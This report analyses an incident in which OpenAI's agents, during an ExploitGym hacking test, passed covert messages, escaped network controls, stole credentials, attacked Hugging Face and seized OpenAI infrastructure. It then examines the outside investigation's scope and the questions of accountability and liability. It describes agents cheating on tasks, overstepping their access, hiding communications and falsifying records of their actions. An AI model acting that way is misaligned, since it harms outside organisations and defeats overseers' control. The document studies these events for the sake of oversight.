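A forensic firm can show when an intruder used a stolen password, and often what the intruder did next. When the intruder is a person, the victim can usually repair its systems without learning more about the motive. Hugging Face fixed the vulnerabilities and replaced its credentials before it knew which model had attacked it.

OpenAI could not treat the matter the same way, because it had built the intruder and was still running it. In early July, it discovered that agents had taken control of Artifactory. It blocked the weaknesses they had used, removed a shared password from new tasks, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. These repairs fixed particular weaknesses but did not address the agents' tendency to look for new ones. By 8 July, agents were leaving messages in folder names instead of in files, and had reached the internet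 again. On 9 July, an agent exploited Artifactory to get around OpenAI's network controls.

Investigators need different evidence to explain that tendency. A network log can show that an agent found 14 Hugging Face passwords on 10 July and posted them where other agents could use them, but not why the agent considered this acceptable. OpenAI had trained the model responsible for most of the break-in to be persistent and to work with other agents. Its training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. To find out how much each of these contributed, investigators could read the agents' reasoning, compare model snapshots from before and after the relevant training, or rerun the task with different instructions.

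In its first disclosure, OpenAI said the evidence suggested that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. That describes their goal but doesn't explain why they were willing to break into another company to reach it. A model that misunderstood its limits might need clearer instructions, while one that understood and ignored them would probably need different training. CrowdStrike was investigating what the models had done in the networks, so OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the models' behaviour separately.

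## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

METR and Redwood Research could study how OpenAI's agents reasoned during the break-in, but not how training had made them willing to break in, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, did the work and published their findings on 26 August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They described the agents in much more detail than OpenAI did in its own report of the same day, and were frank about the terms they had accepted.

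The incident began during a hacking test that OpenAI was running in July 2026. Tens of thousands of agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly on 11 and 12 July. Nearly all were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected a grader to check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grader worked, though OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also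 took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its data, and discovered three days later that its own agents were responsible.

### Seven questions and three visits

OpenAI and the investigators agreed terms on 29 July. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides settled on seven questions:

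1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend any of them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions closely resemble ones that METR had recently proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was fair because an agent with an impossible task has more reason to look for ways to cheat. But OpenAI trained the models, and outside researchers built ExploitGym. Investigators who are allowed to examine the test but not the training are likely to find more causes in the test.

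The original plan allowed two days on site. Wijk and colleagues made three visits totalling six days, and their evidence changed a great deal between the first visit and the last.

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message board records | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | About 150,000 reconstructed entries, then the full 1.2 million | Nothing with confidence |
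| 5 and 6 August | About 285 | The full 1.2 million entries | The transcripts held only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | The full 1.2 million entries | The transcripts covered a little over 90% of message board activity from 7 to 13 July |

A transcript records one agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of an intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. The full message board records arrived late on the last day of the first visit. Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. After piecing these together, the investigators counted more than 70,000 separate messages and files.

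After the first visit, the investigators told OpenAI in a draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. They offered to work with broader records, or to publish what they had with a clear description of what was missing. OpenAI preferred that they publish what they had, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble the broader records. It also invited them back to ask how it had put the existing records together.

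On their second visit, the investigators tested how complete the transcripts were by taking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. A search for signs of intrusion is good at finding agents that broke into something, but it can easily miss agents that planned, advised or gave orders.

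OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had selected more simply by looking for any agent that had used the main message board. Some were already in the earlier set. When the investigators repeated their test on the combined records, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced each one.

The new transcripts changed the investigators' account of events as well as their numbers. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word they kept seeing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was usually the name of a single agent, which had sent hundreds of assignments to others. They also found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. They would have missed both facts if they had published after two days, as originally planned.

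The investigators' freedom to describe gaps in their evidence was probably their best way to get more. Twice they submitted a draft in which they stated how much was missing, and both times OpenAI invited them back. OpenAI may simply have wanted a better report, but it would also have looked bad if the investigators had publicly reported that most of the attack was missing from the records.

Wijk and colleagues still had to rely on OpenAI's word for some of the evidence. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the system the agents had been using and erased their earlier messages. OpenAI attested that no critical step was missing from that period and that it had not redacted the transcripts. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

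### Using GPT-5.6 Sol to study the agents

Three people could not have read these records. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If 1,300 transcripts were only a million tokens each, reading them would take one person 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the incident, do most of the reading. They ran twelve searches across the transcripts, each for a particular kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. In each search, Sol read every section of every transcript, picked out the most relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of Sol then studied the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, and wrote conclusions. People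 checked what they could, but the copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had no time to make much use of some of the searches.

Wijk and colleagues reported several mistakes that they had caught, some of them only after a while:

- Sol left a large amount of data out of an early version of a chart.
- It invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- Its search for falsified records missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the main message board.
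- It described one agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project without making clear that the attempt was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second opinion, another AI agent answered that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents had approved the attempt.

The last mistake is the most worrying because Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk called Sol "very credulous", according to The Indian Express, and Greenblatt joked on social media that the team had carried out a "slop-vestigation". Random mistakes tend to cancel out over 1,300 transcripts, but a consistent bias in the agents' favour would skew every conclusion in the same direction.

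Some findings are therefore more reliable than others. The message counts are fairly reliable, because they come mostly from the message board itself and the investigators could test them. The investigators also checked the times they had reconstructed for individual actions. These were typically within about 12 seconds of a known time, but the largest error was about nine hours.

The conclusions about the agents' motives are weaker. Sol classified 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour as seeking information about the grader, but the investigators had no time to inspect those classifications closely. Their finding that agents only rarely reasoned about hiding from people, as opposed to automated checks, needs even more caution, because an overly trusting reader would tend to reach the same conclusion. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their searches could have missed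 stronger examples of such reasoning. They did not notice Sol lying to them, but they could not rule it out and doubted that they would have noticed.

A model from another company might have excused the agents less often, though OpenAI would have been reluctant to send its confidential records to a competitor. OpenAI could have avoided that problem by running an openly available model on its own computers. Hugging Face had used an open model in its own investigation. Having a second model read even some of the records would have shown whether Sol's judgements about deception depended on the choice of model.

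### What OpenAI left out of scope

The agreement ruled out every question beyond the seven. The investigators were not to assess:

- the agents' misconduct in training before 26 June, which went back to May
- their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July
- whether they had attacked other organisations for reasons unconnected with Hugging Face
- how much damage they had done to security
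- whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective
- OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs
- how the behaviour had arisen in training, and how to correct it
- whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances

The agreed period for the investigation was 18 days, but virtually all the evidence came from 7 July or later, so The Indian Express's description of the scope as a single week is close to the truth in practice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first message to each other to 12 May and the company's discovery of the problem to 19 July. The investigators looked closely at about a tenth of those 69 days.

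OpenAI told the investigators that it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator-level access to the package system that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. The transcripts and Hugging Face's own account both support the second date. These limits are sensible for an inquiry into what happened to Hugging Face, but much less suitable for an inquiry into the agents. On 13 July, agents regained administrator-level access to one of OpenAI's systems, and Wijk and colleagues reported that they didn't know whether or how the agents had used it.

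### Redactions, credits and the next invitation

From the start, the investigators could give a general description of the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. Where it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers something was missing. If they failed to agree about something important, the investigators could say so in a statement at the top of the report. In the published statement, they said that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

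This arrangement is useful because readers learn whether a redaction matters even when they can't learn what was redacted. It is better than the terms of METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring, which did not let the two organizations disclose redactions independently.

OpenAI also limited how much of the agents' raw reasoning the investigators could quote publicly. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one, citing intellectual property. The investigators included labelled paraphrases of others, but exact wording matters a good deal in judging what an agent intended. They were so unsure what one passage meant that they published neither the words nor a paraphrase, which left readers unable to try interpreting it themselves. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used that would have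 helped readers judge how unusual it was.

The investigators took no fee, but over the six days they used an estimated $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI raised their usage limit tenfold between the first visit and the last. The work would have been impossible without these credits, so an outsider would find such an inquiry hard to carry out without the company's help.

The investigators also admitted that worry about deterring developers from future invitations had influenced their drafting and redactions. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explained that METR's work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". OpenAI had commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators had made changes in response, but they stood by their substantive claims.

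Readers can't tell which passages would have been different without these pressures. The effect could range from a gentler adjective to a criticism moved from the summary to a footnote. Readers would have learned much more from an appendix on the main disagreements with OpenAI and how each one ended, though OpenAI could have redacted that too.

### Critics and replies

Buck Shlegeris, one of the investigation's sharpest critics, is chief executive of Redwood, which took part in it. He said in The Indian Express that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure probably mattered more for understanding how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

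Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, disagreed that trade secrets justify such tight limits. She argued that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also care about their intellectual property.

Members of Congress raised similar concerns. In a letter to Altman on 9 September, Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators any information they requested, and why it had given them data from such a limited period. He had a new reason to ask, because other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Wijk and colleagues had estimated that only a small minority of the relevant messages had passed outside the package system. The two findings don't necessarily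 conflict, because the posts may have concerned other tasks or dates, but the investigators couldn't find out within the scope they had.

OpenAI has used the report to answer questions about its conduct. When Representative Greg Casar asked it to release the agents' logs, OpenAI referred him to several publications, including the METR and Redwood assessment. Casar called the response "insufficient" and noted that OpenAI had still not released the logs. Even an honest outside report can help a company in this way, because people who hear of an independent investigation may assume that it covered the safeguards and the repairs.

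The investigators defended the exercise but did not deny its limits. They praised OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and called the work "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations of such incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson also called it an important precedent and said the company would use what it learned to better support future investigations.

The critics are right that this was not an independent inquiry into the incident as a whole. OpenAI chose the dates and supplied the evidence, and the investigators had agreed not to examine the company's conduct. Within those limits, they seem to have reached their own conclusions. In its account of 26 August, OpenAI calls agents looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident and mentions the agents' worries about the grader as a further factor. Wijk and colleagues treat those worries as the main factor. They found that the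 agents could produce the answers before they attacked, which suggests the attack was more an attempt to cover up cheating than a search for answers. OpenAI reviewed the investigators' report before publication, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's in advance, and confirming its claims was outside their scope.

Readers still lack some basic facts that were within the investigation's scope. The second of the seven questions was what instructions the agents had. The investigators answered in general terms, saying that the agents were to use only the intended software flaw and would fail if they used another approach. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt, and the company did not respond when she asked about it. The wording could help show whether the agents misunderstood a limit or ignored it.

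### Who decided each matter

The investigators made most of the judgements about what the evidence meant. OpenAI kept nearly all the others.

| Matter | Who decided | What the outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed the seven questions | Propose questions and tell readers what was excluded |
| Evidence | OpenAI selected and supplied it | Ask for more, test how complete it was and report gaps |
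| Findings | The investigators for their report, OpenAI for its own | Reach their own conclusions, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Severity | OpenAI | Describe the agents' behaviour, but not assess the extent of the damage |
| Remedy | OpenAI | Nothing within this investigation |
| Publication | The investigators wrote the report; OpenAI could redact non-public information | Mark redactions in agreed words and say whether other important information was missing |

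The largest value judgements concern how severe the incident was and how to remedy it. OpenAI did not play the incident down, calling it a "warning shot" for itself and the world, but it also emphasised that customer data and the working of its products were unaffected. That could reassure someone who measures severity by harm to customers. But if severity is measured by how much control OpenAI lost over its own models, the days after 13 July would matter most, and the outsiders could not examine them.

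OpenAI also decided what fixes were sufficient. It locked away the main model, delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and published a plan to improve containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. These steps are substantial and may well be the right ones, but judging whether they are adequate requires deciding what likelihood of another incident is acceptable when training resumes. The published plan doesn't give a figure. The separate test of OpenAI's monitoring examined the system as it stood in July, before most of these changes.

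OpenAI said its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. The committee could have assessed the company's choices more independently than the staff who made them. Blumenthal asked when the committee had learned of the breaches, what role it had played in the work with outsiders, and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the committee weighed the remaining risk itself or accepted the staff's view of it.

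### METR's proposal for finding root causes

METR published a plan for such investigations on 28 July, one day before it agreed to the much narrower terms at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, METR wants developers to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations, or at least review them closely.

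Under the plan, investigators would first establish what the agents did and what they might have done in a more serious case. They would then look for the cause by asking whether particular training runs rewarded this kind of behaviour, whether it appeared gradually or suddenly, and whether the developer's planned changes would address the cause or only the latest symptom. The work at OpenAI covered much of the first part and almost none of the second.

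The difference in access was just as large. METR's plan is for investigators to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. At OpenAI they could use Sol but not the research model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. There is an obvious safety argument for locking up a model that has just broken into another company, but it means nobody can run the experiments that would best separate one cause from another. For example, investigators could give the model the same impossible tasks and tell it that nobody would check how it obtained the flags. If it then submitted the flags and stopped, the imagined grader would look like a major cause of the attack, but if it kept attacking other systems, they would have to look for other causes.

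METR also wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents. The most thorough version would include retraining a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. None of this was in scope at OpenAI. The investigators did get nearly complete transcripts for the main week and in-depth conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, both of which are on METR's list.

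OpenAI did look for causes in training itself. In its August account it reported that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. It also found strong evidence that unsolvable tasks mattered. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

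(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

This helps explain which agents went looking for help, but not why they were willing to attack another company to get it, since an agent could also respond to an impossible task by giving up. The evidence from training is more directly relevant to that question, but readers have only OpenAI's analysis of its own records.

METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower inquiries could establish basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI, which took four weeks from agreement to publication, fits this idea of a narrower first stage. A second stage would need a new agreement. METR later asked OpenAI to let it analyse incidents inside the company, but the assessment the two organisations announced in November covers misbehaviour in a single training run.

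### The state of METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic has had incidents of its own, in which agents escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks. According to the Indian Express, the cases Anthropic and Meta reported were smaller in scale than OpenAI's. In its spring study of four developers, METR had already recorded 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, sometimes trying to cover their tracks.

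By 30 September 2026, METR had published no report on Anthropic's incidents, according to its list of publications. The list did include reviews of the company's risk reports, the March test of the company's internal monitoring, and a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. That day, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face incident and similar risks across the industry.

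In October, Anthropic gave METR's six-person team employee-level access, which could support a deeper inquiry than the one at OpenAI, particularly if the team can run the models involved and examine their training. Until METR publishes a report on Anthropic's incidents, the public cannot compare METR's findings with the company's own account.

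## Who answers when an outside judgement is wrong

An outside evaluator may clear a model that later does harm, and an investigator may blame the wrong cause. A strict definition of accountability helps in working out who has to answer for such mistakes. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, a parliament or a supervisor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

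Much of what people call accountability doesn't meet this definition. A company that publishes a frank incident report is transparent, but its readers can't make it answer their questions. Consulting the public before a decision doesn't count either, because accountability concerns past conduct. Bovens does include obligations that an actor takes on voluntarily, such as audits, so AI evaluation could qualify even where no law requires it. The forum doesn't have to punish anyone, but some consequence must be possible, even an informal one such as publicity that ends a career.

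The table applies this definition to four of the parties involved in AI evaluations and investigations.

| Party | Who can question it | Must it answer? | What could happen to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Board safety committee, attorneys general, courts, and evaluators within their scope | Yes to courts and valid subpoenas; evaluators get the cooperation they negotiated | A halted release, court orders, penalties, bad publicity |
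| Outside evaluator | The developers it tests, its own board and funders, other researchers | To developers, as far as the contract requires; rarely to the public | Loss of access, income or reputation |
| Forensic firm | Its client and often the client's lawyers | Yes, under its contract; a court may also order disclosure of a report | Loss of clients, a claim for breach of contract |
| Government institute | Ministers and, through them, parliament | Yes | New leadership, a smaller budget, a narrower role |

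The evaluator's position is the strangest of the four because the developers it tests can punish it by withholding future access, while someone harmed by a model it wrongly cleared has no comparable way to make the evaluator explain itself. Evaluators can also hold developers to account in a limited way, by asking questions and embarrassing a company with the answers. Each therefore answers to the other, but the developer usually has the stronger sanction.

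State attorneys general are a better example of a forum. On 24 August 2026, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California served its own subpoena about five weeks later (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, so OpenAI could not simply decline as it could with METR. Even so, California later complained that the company had sent little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

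### The problem of many hands

A forum also has to work out whose conduct to judge. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson named this difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Blaming the person at the top may be unfair if that person could not have known what was happening, while blaming everybody treats a junior clerk like the director who gave the order. Thompson preferred to judge individuals by what they contributed and what they knew or should have known.

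Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing some of them. The software contained errors, but the manufacturer had also left out hardware safety devices that it had fitted to earlier machines, and operators could learn very little from the error messages. Nissenbaum worried that people would come to treat such harms as accidents that nobody has to answer for. She also distinguished accountability from liability to pay compensation, since a company can pay its victims without anyone having to explain what they did.

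The problem gets worse with time because, as Bovens points out, committee members often leave before anyone can see that their decisions worked badly. In AI this can happen within months, because developers replace models quickly and experts move between developers and evaluators. By the time anyone finds a fault in a model, the person who cleared it may work for the company that built it.

Bovens describes holding the whole organisation to account as a practical way round this. A court can then fine a company without establishing which employee did what. This works well when one company did everything, but less well when a developer and an evaluator both contributed, because each can blame the other.

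In the summer of 2026, Meta told one of its models to hack a fictitious company in a test, and the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Meta's explanation that Irregular, a contractor helping to run the tests, had wrongly let the model reach the internet. Anthropic said the same misconfiguration by Irregular had led to three cases in which Anthropic's models hacked outside companies. Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, said it had resolved the issues and was developing new standards for testing models safely.

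The developers' explanation may be accurate, but it covers only part of the cause. Someone gave the imaginary target a name that a real company was using, and nobody caught the clash. The developers had built models that could break into a company, and chose Irregular to help test them. The hacked companies had no say in any of this. The fairest arrangement for them would be for the developer to answer for the whole incident and then recover any losses from its contractor. The hacked companies would not have to work out who had configured the network, and developers would have a strong reason to check their contractors' work.

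### When the harm falls outside the scope

An evaluator can also do its job well and still contribute to a bad decision. Suppose a developer wants to let 5,000 agents with internet access work on its software. It asks an evaluator whether a single agent could break into a well-defended network. The evaluator tests this carefully for three weeks, finds the agent can't do it, and notes in its report that it did not test agents working in groups. The developer's safety staff cite the result, and the chief executive approves the plan. Two months later, several hundred agents work together to break into a hospital's booking system, and patients miss treatment.

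Everyone involved has a reasonable defence. The evaluator answered the question it was given, and the safety staff reported the answer accurately. The chief executive relied on the staff and an independent report, and the engineers who connected the agents to the internet followed an approved plan.

The mistake was to treat a result about one danger as a result about all of them. Suppose the staff originally put the chance of a serious break-in at 2%, made up of 0.5% from agents acting alone and 1.5% from agents acting together. If the favourable test cuts the first figure to a tenth, the remaining risk is

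0.05% + 1.5% = 1.55%.

A chief executive who thought the test had cut the whole risk to a tenth would put it at 0.2%, almost eight times too low.

The developer should answer for this harm. It chose the scope, knew how it planned to use the agents, and decided to accept a danger that nobody had tested. The evaluator would share the responsibility if the facts were slightly different:

- It saw agents trying to contact each other during the tests, but left this out because groups were outside the scope.
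- It wrote in the summary that the agents were safe to deploy, and mentioned the limits only in an appendix.
- It knew about the plan for 5,000 agents and agreed to a scope that could tell the developer almost nothing about it.

The last of these is the most relevant to current practice. Evaluators often accept a narrow scope because the alternative is no access at all, and that can be a sensible choice. But the developer can then say that an independent organisation tested its model, so an evaluator that accepts such terms should make its findings hard to quote without their limits.

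### Whether evaluators shift responsibility away from developers

Anthropic and some of its critics disagree about how outside evaluation affects a developer's responsibility. When Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, it said that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability, but help to make it more verifiable". It added that it remained responsible for the safety of its models.

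Anthropic is largely right about its formal responsibility. A company does not normally escape its legal duties by hiring someone to check its work, and if Anthropic ever blamed Faculty for missing a danger, critics could quote this statement against it. But being accountable in Bovens's sense takes more than accepting responsibility. It requires a body that could question Anthropic about what Faculty finds and impose consequences, and the statement does not identify one. An evaluator can also reduce accountability informally if officials and journalists ask fewer questions once they hear that outsiders have checked.

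An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, makes the opposite case. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree widely about how likely this is. The adviser thinks reasonable disagreement about whether a research programme could kill everyone is enough reason to stop it, and that a company that wants to continue should have to prove the programme is safe. On this view, evaluators put the burden of proof on the public, because they let the company continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. The adviser also argues that evaluation makes sense only if a law requires companies to act on the results, and that it draws people and money away from campaigning for such laws.

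However, evaluators did not put the burden there. Most products can go on sale before anyone has proved them safe, and developers could still release models if every AI evaluator closed. The burden can move, as it did in American drug law. In 1938, after a poisonous remedy killed more than 100 people, Congress required drug makers to show that new medicines were safe. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, it required them to show that the medicines also worked. Regulators could apply those rules only because they had scientists who could tell good evidence from bad. Enforcing a law that required AI developers to prove their models safe would take people with similar skills, many of whom now work for evaluators.

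The adviser has a stronger case about inconclusive results. If an evaluator can't tell whether a model is dangerous and the developer releases it anyway, the developer has put the burden on the evaluator. But a developer can also take on the burden itself, as Anthropic did when it strengthened Claude Opus 4's protections as a precaution. Who bears the burden therefore depends on what the developer does when the evidence is unclear, and an evaluator can influence that by stating prominently that it could not reach a conclusion.

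A third view is that evaluators increase accountability when they give evidence to a body that has the power to act. This fits Bovens's account well. He notes that ombudsmen and public audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually can't enforce their suggestions. Parliament can then put pressure on the minister responsible. An evaluator with no power to act could have the same effect if its findings reached a regulator, a court or a legislature.

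Evaluators already do some of this. Transluce will report in full to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, though that committee belongs to the company. METR's president has testified before the US Senate. Officials could also demand evidence that evaluators hold, because a confidentiality agreement does not normally defeat a valid subpoena. An obvious example is the full 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring system.

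The main difficulty is that developers may show evaluators less if they expect the findings to reach a prosecutor. This is a serious drawback while access remains voluntary, and the people who gave METR frank interviews at OpenAI might have been much more careful if they had expected that. The body with the power to act must also use it, and New York City mostly failed to enforce its law on hiring algorithms. Even so, the third view seems the strongest, because it explains when both of the others are right. Evaluation makes a company's claims easier to verify, as Anthropic says, but if nobody can act on the results, the company can carry on much as before while citing the evaluation.

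### What contracts and liability law can reach

A contract between a developer and an evaluator mainly protects the two of them. If the evaluator promised 200 tests and ran 50, the developer could demand its money back or sue. The patients in the hospital example could not normally enforce that promise, because they were not parties to the contract. The developer may not want to sue either, because a lawsuit would reveal that its safety evidence was poor. Contracts can also cap what the evaluator has to pay, or make the developer cover claims against the evaluator.

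Outsiders would usually have to rely on the law of negligence, and the best-known American case on auditors is discouraging for them. In 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven & Company certified accounts showing that Fred Stern & Company, a rubber importer, was worth more than $1 million. Stern was insolvent, and its staff had made up more than $700,000 in debts owed to it. Touche had supplied 32 numbered copies of the accounts, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders, but not which lenders. One lender, Ultramares, relied on the accounts when it lent Stern money, and lost that money.

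In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that the auditor Touche was not liable for carelessness to Ultramares, an outside party. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that auditors would otherwise face "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court ordered a new trial on the fraud claim. An auditor who certifies accounts without genuinely believing them can be liable to outsiders for fraud, and a jury may treat very gross carelessness as evidence that the auditor didn't believe them.

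Later courts have relaxed the rule to different degrees. Many follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, which lets people sue over careless information if they belong to a limited group that the supplier meant to guide, or knew its client meant to guide. California's Supreme Court took broadly this approach in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992) and refused to extend liability to everyone who might foreseeably rely on an audit. A bank that lost money by relying on an evaluation prepared for it would therefore have a much better claim than a bank that found the same report online.

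These cases concern lost money, but American courts are more willing to compensate people for physical injury. Under another rule in the *Restatement*, someone who provides a service needed to protect others can be liable for injuries caused by carelessness, for instance if the carelessness increased the danger or somebody relied on the service. The rule also covers unpaid work, so METR's refusal of fees would not automatically protect it. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* because the magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval, allegedly without examining them properly.

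An evaluator that declares a model safe for release would be in a similar position to the magazine. One that reports a test score and explains the score's limits would be much harder to sue. This gives evaluators a good reason to avoid overclaiming. It could also make them too cautious to tell the public what a result means, much as forensic firms follow their lawyers' advice to leave out recommendations.

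A European case resembles the hospital example more closely. PIP, a French company, secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017) that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, but must act if there is evidence that a product may break the rules. The court left it to national law to decide when patients can claim compensation, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. An AI evaluator could reasonably follow the same principle. It doesn't have to test everything, but it should report a warning sign it comes across, even outside its scope.

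An organisation with little money can't pay large damages under any liability rule. If a model caused $1 billion of damage, a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff could pay only a tiny part of it, and the lawsuit would probably force the nonprofit to close. Insurance could help, but developers would still have to pay most of the cost for victims to be compensated.

### California's suit against OpenAI

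California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack on Hugging Face was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

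According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting agents into other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a considerable number of people. California wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, and wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

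How the court counts violations would make an enormous difference to the penalty. If it treated 80 losses of control as one violation each by both OpenAI defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. If it instead counted every Californian who saw a misleading statement, a million people would make the total $5 billion. The orders may matter more than the money in any case, because a judge could require safeguards that no evaluator has the power to impose.

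California's complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants, and its opening paragraphs blame the company's own safeguards, monitoring and culture without mentioning outside evaluators. It also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common device that lets the state add parties later, but nothing suggests that these are meant to include evaluators. Public Citizen and three other nonprofits took the same approach in a separate suit filed four days earlier. Every defendant in their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), belongs to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or SpaceX.

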